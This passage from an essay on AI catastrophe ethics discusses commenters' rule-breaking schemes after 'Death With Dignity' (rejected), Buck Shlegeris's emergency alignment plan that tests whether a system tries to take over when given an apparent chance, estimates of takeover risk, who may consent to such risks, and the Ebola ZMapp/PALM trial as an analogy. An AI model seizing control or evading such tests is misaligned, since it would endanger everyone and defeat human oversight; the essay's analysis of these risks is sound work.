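Critch can now point out that AI companies' leaders have asked for binding rules, partly because of what their own systems did. But as of early December 2026, no government had come close to the complete stop that Yudkowsky thinks is necessary.

### Schemes that break ordinary moral rules

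Some readers of "Death With Dignity" thought desperate people should stop worrying about ethics. One wrote that a cornered rat should always fight, and that people should break moral rules for even a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving humanity. The same reader suggested giving researchers unlimited methamphetamine and LSD, and letting a colleague control an electrode in the pleasure centre of each researcher's brain.

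Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then almost certainly die anyway. He told the reader not to damage the reputations of people gathering resources and watching for a lucky break. In his view, people who abandon their ethics imagine they must be getting something in return, but they only hurt the worlds that might have survived.

The gain formula supports him in this case. If the baseline chance of survival is 2%, a plan with a 1 in 100,000 chance of rescuing a lost world is worthwhile only if it has less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of ruining a world that would have survived. Nobody can estimate the effects of a scandal that precisely. Another commenter similarly said that people who think they have found such a tiny advantage are often wrong about whether it is an advantage.

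Another reader suspected that people sometimes use side effects as an excuse. They may be uncomfortable with breaking a moral rule and stop looking for further consequences once they have found a reason to keep it. That probably happens, and the formula wouldn't rule out an unethical plan with a large, well-supported chance of success. Someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results would still reject such a plan. Judging the schemes in the comments doesn't require settling that disagreement, because nobody gave a good reason to think any of them would work.

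### Who may impose a risk on everyone?

Even a plan that improves the odds may expose people to a danger they never agreed to. In early 2023, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described in a talk how a company might align a very powerful AI system if it had to do so soon. In his example, the company fears that unless it uses its own system, a less careful rival will cause a catastrophe. He suggested using AI to help people evaluate the system's work, and testing whether the system misbehaves when given what looks like a chance to take over.

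He later regretted sounding so relaxed. He thought that if companies followed such a plan within the next ten years, the chance of an AI takeover would be 10–20%. He called this a massive risk and said it was totally unacceptable for companies to impose it on the world by themselves. The benefits of getting advanced AI ten years sooner would not justify it. If a takeover killed everyone, a 10% chance of one would mean about 800 million expected deaths.

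Shlegeris still thought the plan worth developing, because companies might otherwise do something even riskier. A researcher can prepare for an emergency without approving of the people who cause it. But when a company makes this argument, it is close to the "others would do it worse" defence, and the company may have helped create the race it uses as an excuse. Shlegeris said the plan makes sense only in very dire circumstances, which would be a massive failure of coordination. He hoped that developers could instead reduce the risk to about 1% by moving more slowly and finding much better evidence of safety.

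A company's leaders may also have less to lose than the public. They could gain enormous wealth and influence if the gamble succeeds and may lose their position if they hold back, which can tempt them to gamble for resurrection. This makes them poor judges of how much risk others should bear, even if they understand the technology best.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss who should vote on this kind of decision. If only those able to act can vote, two companies out of three could approve something that almost everyone else opposes. Such a vote would also exclude the most cautious people, who decided years ago that the technology was too dangerous to develop. Including everyone affected is fairer, but many voters would know little about AI.

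Requiring unanimous consent would not work either, because at least one person in eight billion will object to anything, including a halt. Elected governments and international agreements are the most practical substitute, although they leave out children, future generations and people living under dictators.

### The Ebola precedent

Medicine has rules for using unproven treatments. When a large Ebola outbreak began in West Africa in 2014, the disease was killing a high proportion of patients, and doctors had no proven treatment or vaccine. Some experimental drugs had worked well in animals, but nobody had properly tested them in people with Ebola.

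In August 2014, during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, a World Health Organization expert panel agreed that it was ethical to offer patients unproven treatments under certain conditions. Doctors had to be open about the care they gave, obtain informed consent, let patients refuse, protect their privacy and dignity, and involve the community. They also had a duty to collect and share all their results, and to test the treatments in proper clinical trials as soon as possible.

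The panel therefore accepted part of the no-alternative argument. It held that doctors could try an unproven treatment for a deadly disease when no proven one existed, but that they still had to find out whether it worked.

One of the drugs was ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies. Two American aid workers who took it in 2014 recovered, but other patients who took it died. In a small later trial, 8 of the 36 patients given ZMapp and standard care died, compared with 13 of the 35 given standard care alone. The result was encouraging, but chance could have explained the difference, and the outbreak ended before the researchers could enrol enough patients to be sure.

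A later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo allowed a better test. The PALM trial, which began in November 2018, randomly assigned patients to ZMapp or one of three other drugs, in addition to standard care, and the researchers counted how many died within 28 days. They added one of the three, REGN-EB3, after the trial had started, so they compared it only with ZMapp patients who joined from then on.

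| Drug | Deaths within 28 days | Deaths in the ZMapp comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| REGN-EB3 | 52 of 155 (33.5%) | 79 of 154 (51.3%) |
| MAb114 | 61 of 174 (35.1%) | 84 of 169 (49.7%) |
| Remdesivir | 93 of 175 (53.1%) | 84 of 169 (49.7%) |

In August 2019, an independent board monitoring the results recommended that new patients receive only REGN-EB3 or MAb114. Everyone in the trial received one of the drugs, so the trial can't show whether ZMapp or remdesivir was better than standard care alone. But it did show that REGN-EB3 and MAb114 saved many more lives than ZMapp, which had once looked like the best hope. If doctors had kept giving everyone ZMapp because they had nothing better, they would not have learned this.

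Supporters of an unorthodox AI plan could meet some of the panel's conditions. They could publish their results, including failures, and give independent people the power to stop the work. In place of the animal studies, they could run tests on weaker AI systems, though these results also might not carry over.

The comparison fails for plans carried out with a superintelligence. The PALM researchers learned which drugs worked by comparing hundreds of patients, about 290 of whom died, and doctors could then treat later patients better. If the first superintelligence kills everyone, nobody will be left to try a better plan. Doctors also had a rough idea of how many people would die without a new drug, whereas estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe without the plan range from almost zero to almost 100%.

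An Ebola patient could also refuse an experimental drug, and one who accepted it mainly risked their own life, whereas nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. A company could ask governments for permission, and those governments could consult their citizens, but this would still be weaker than the consent the panel required for a single dose of ZMapp.
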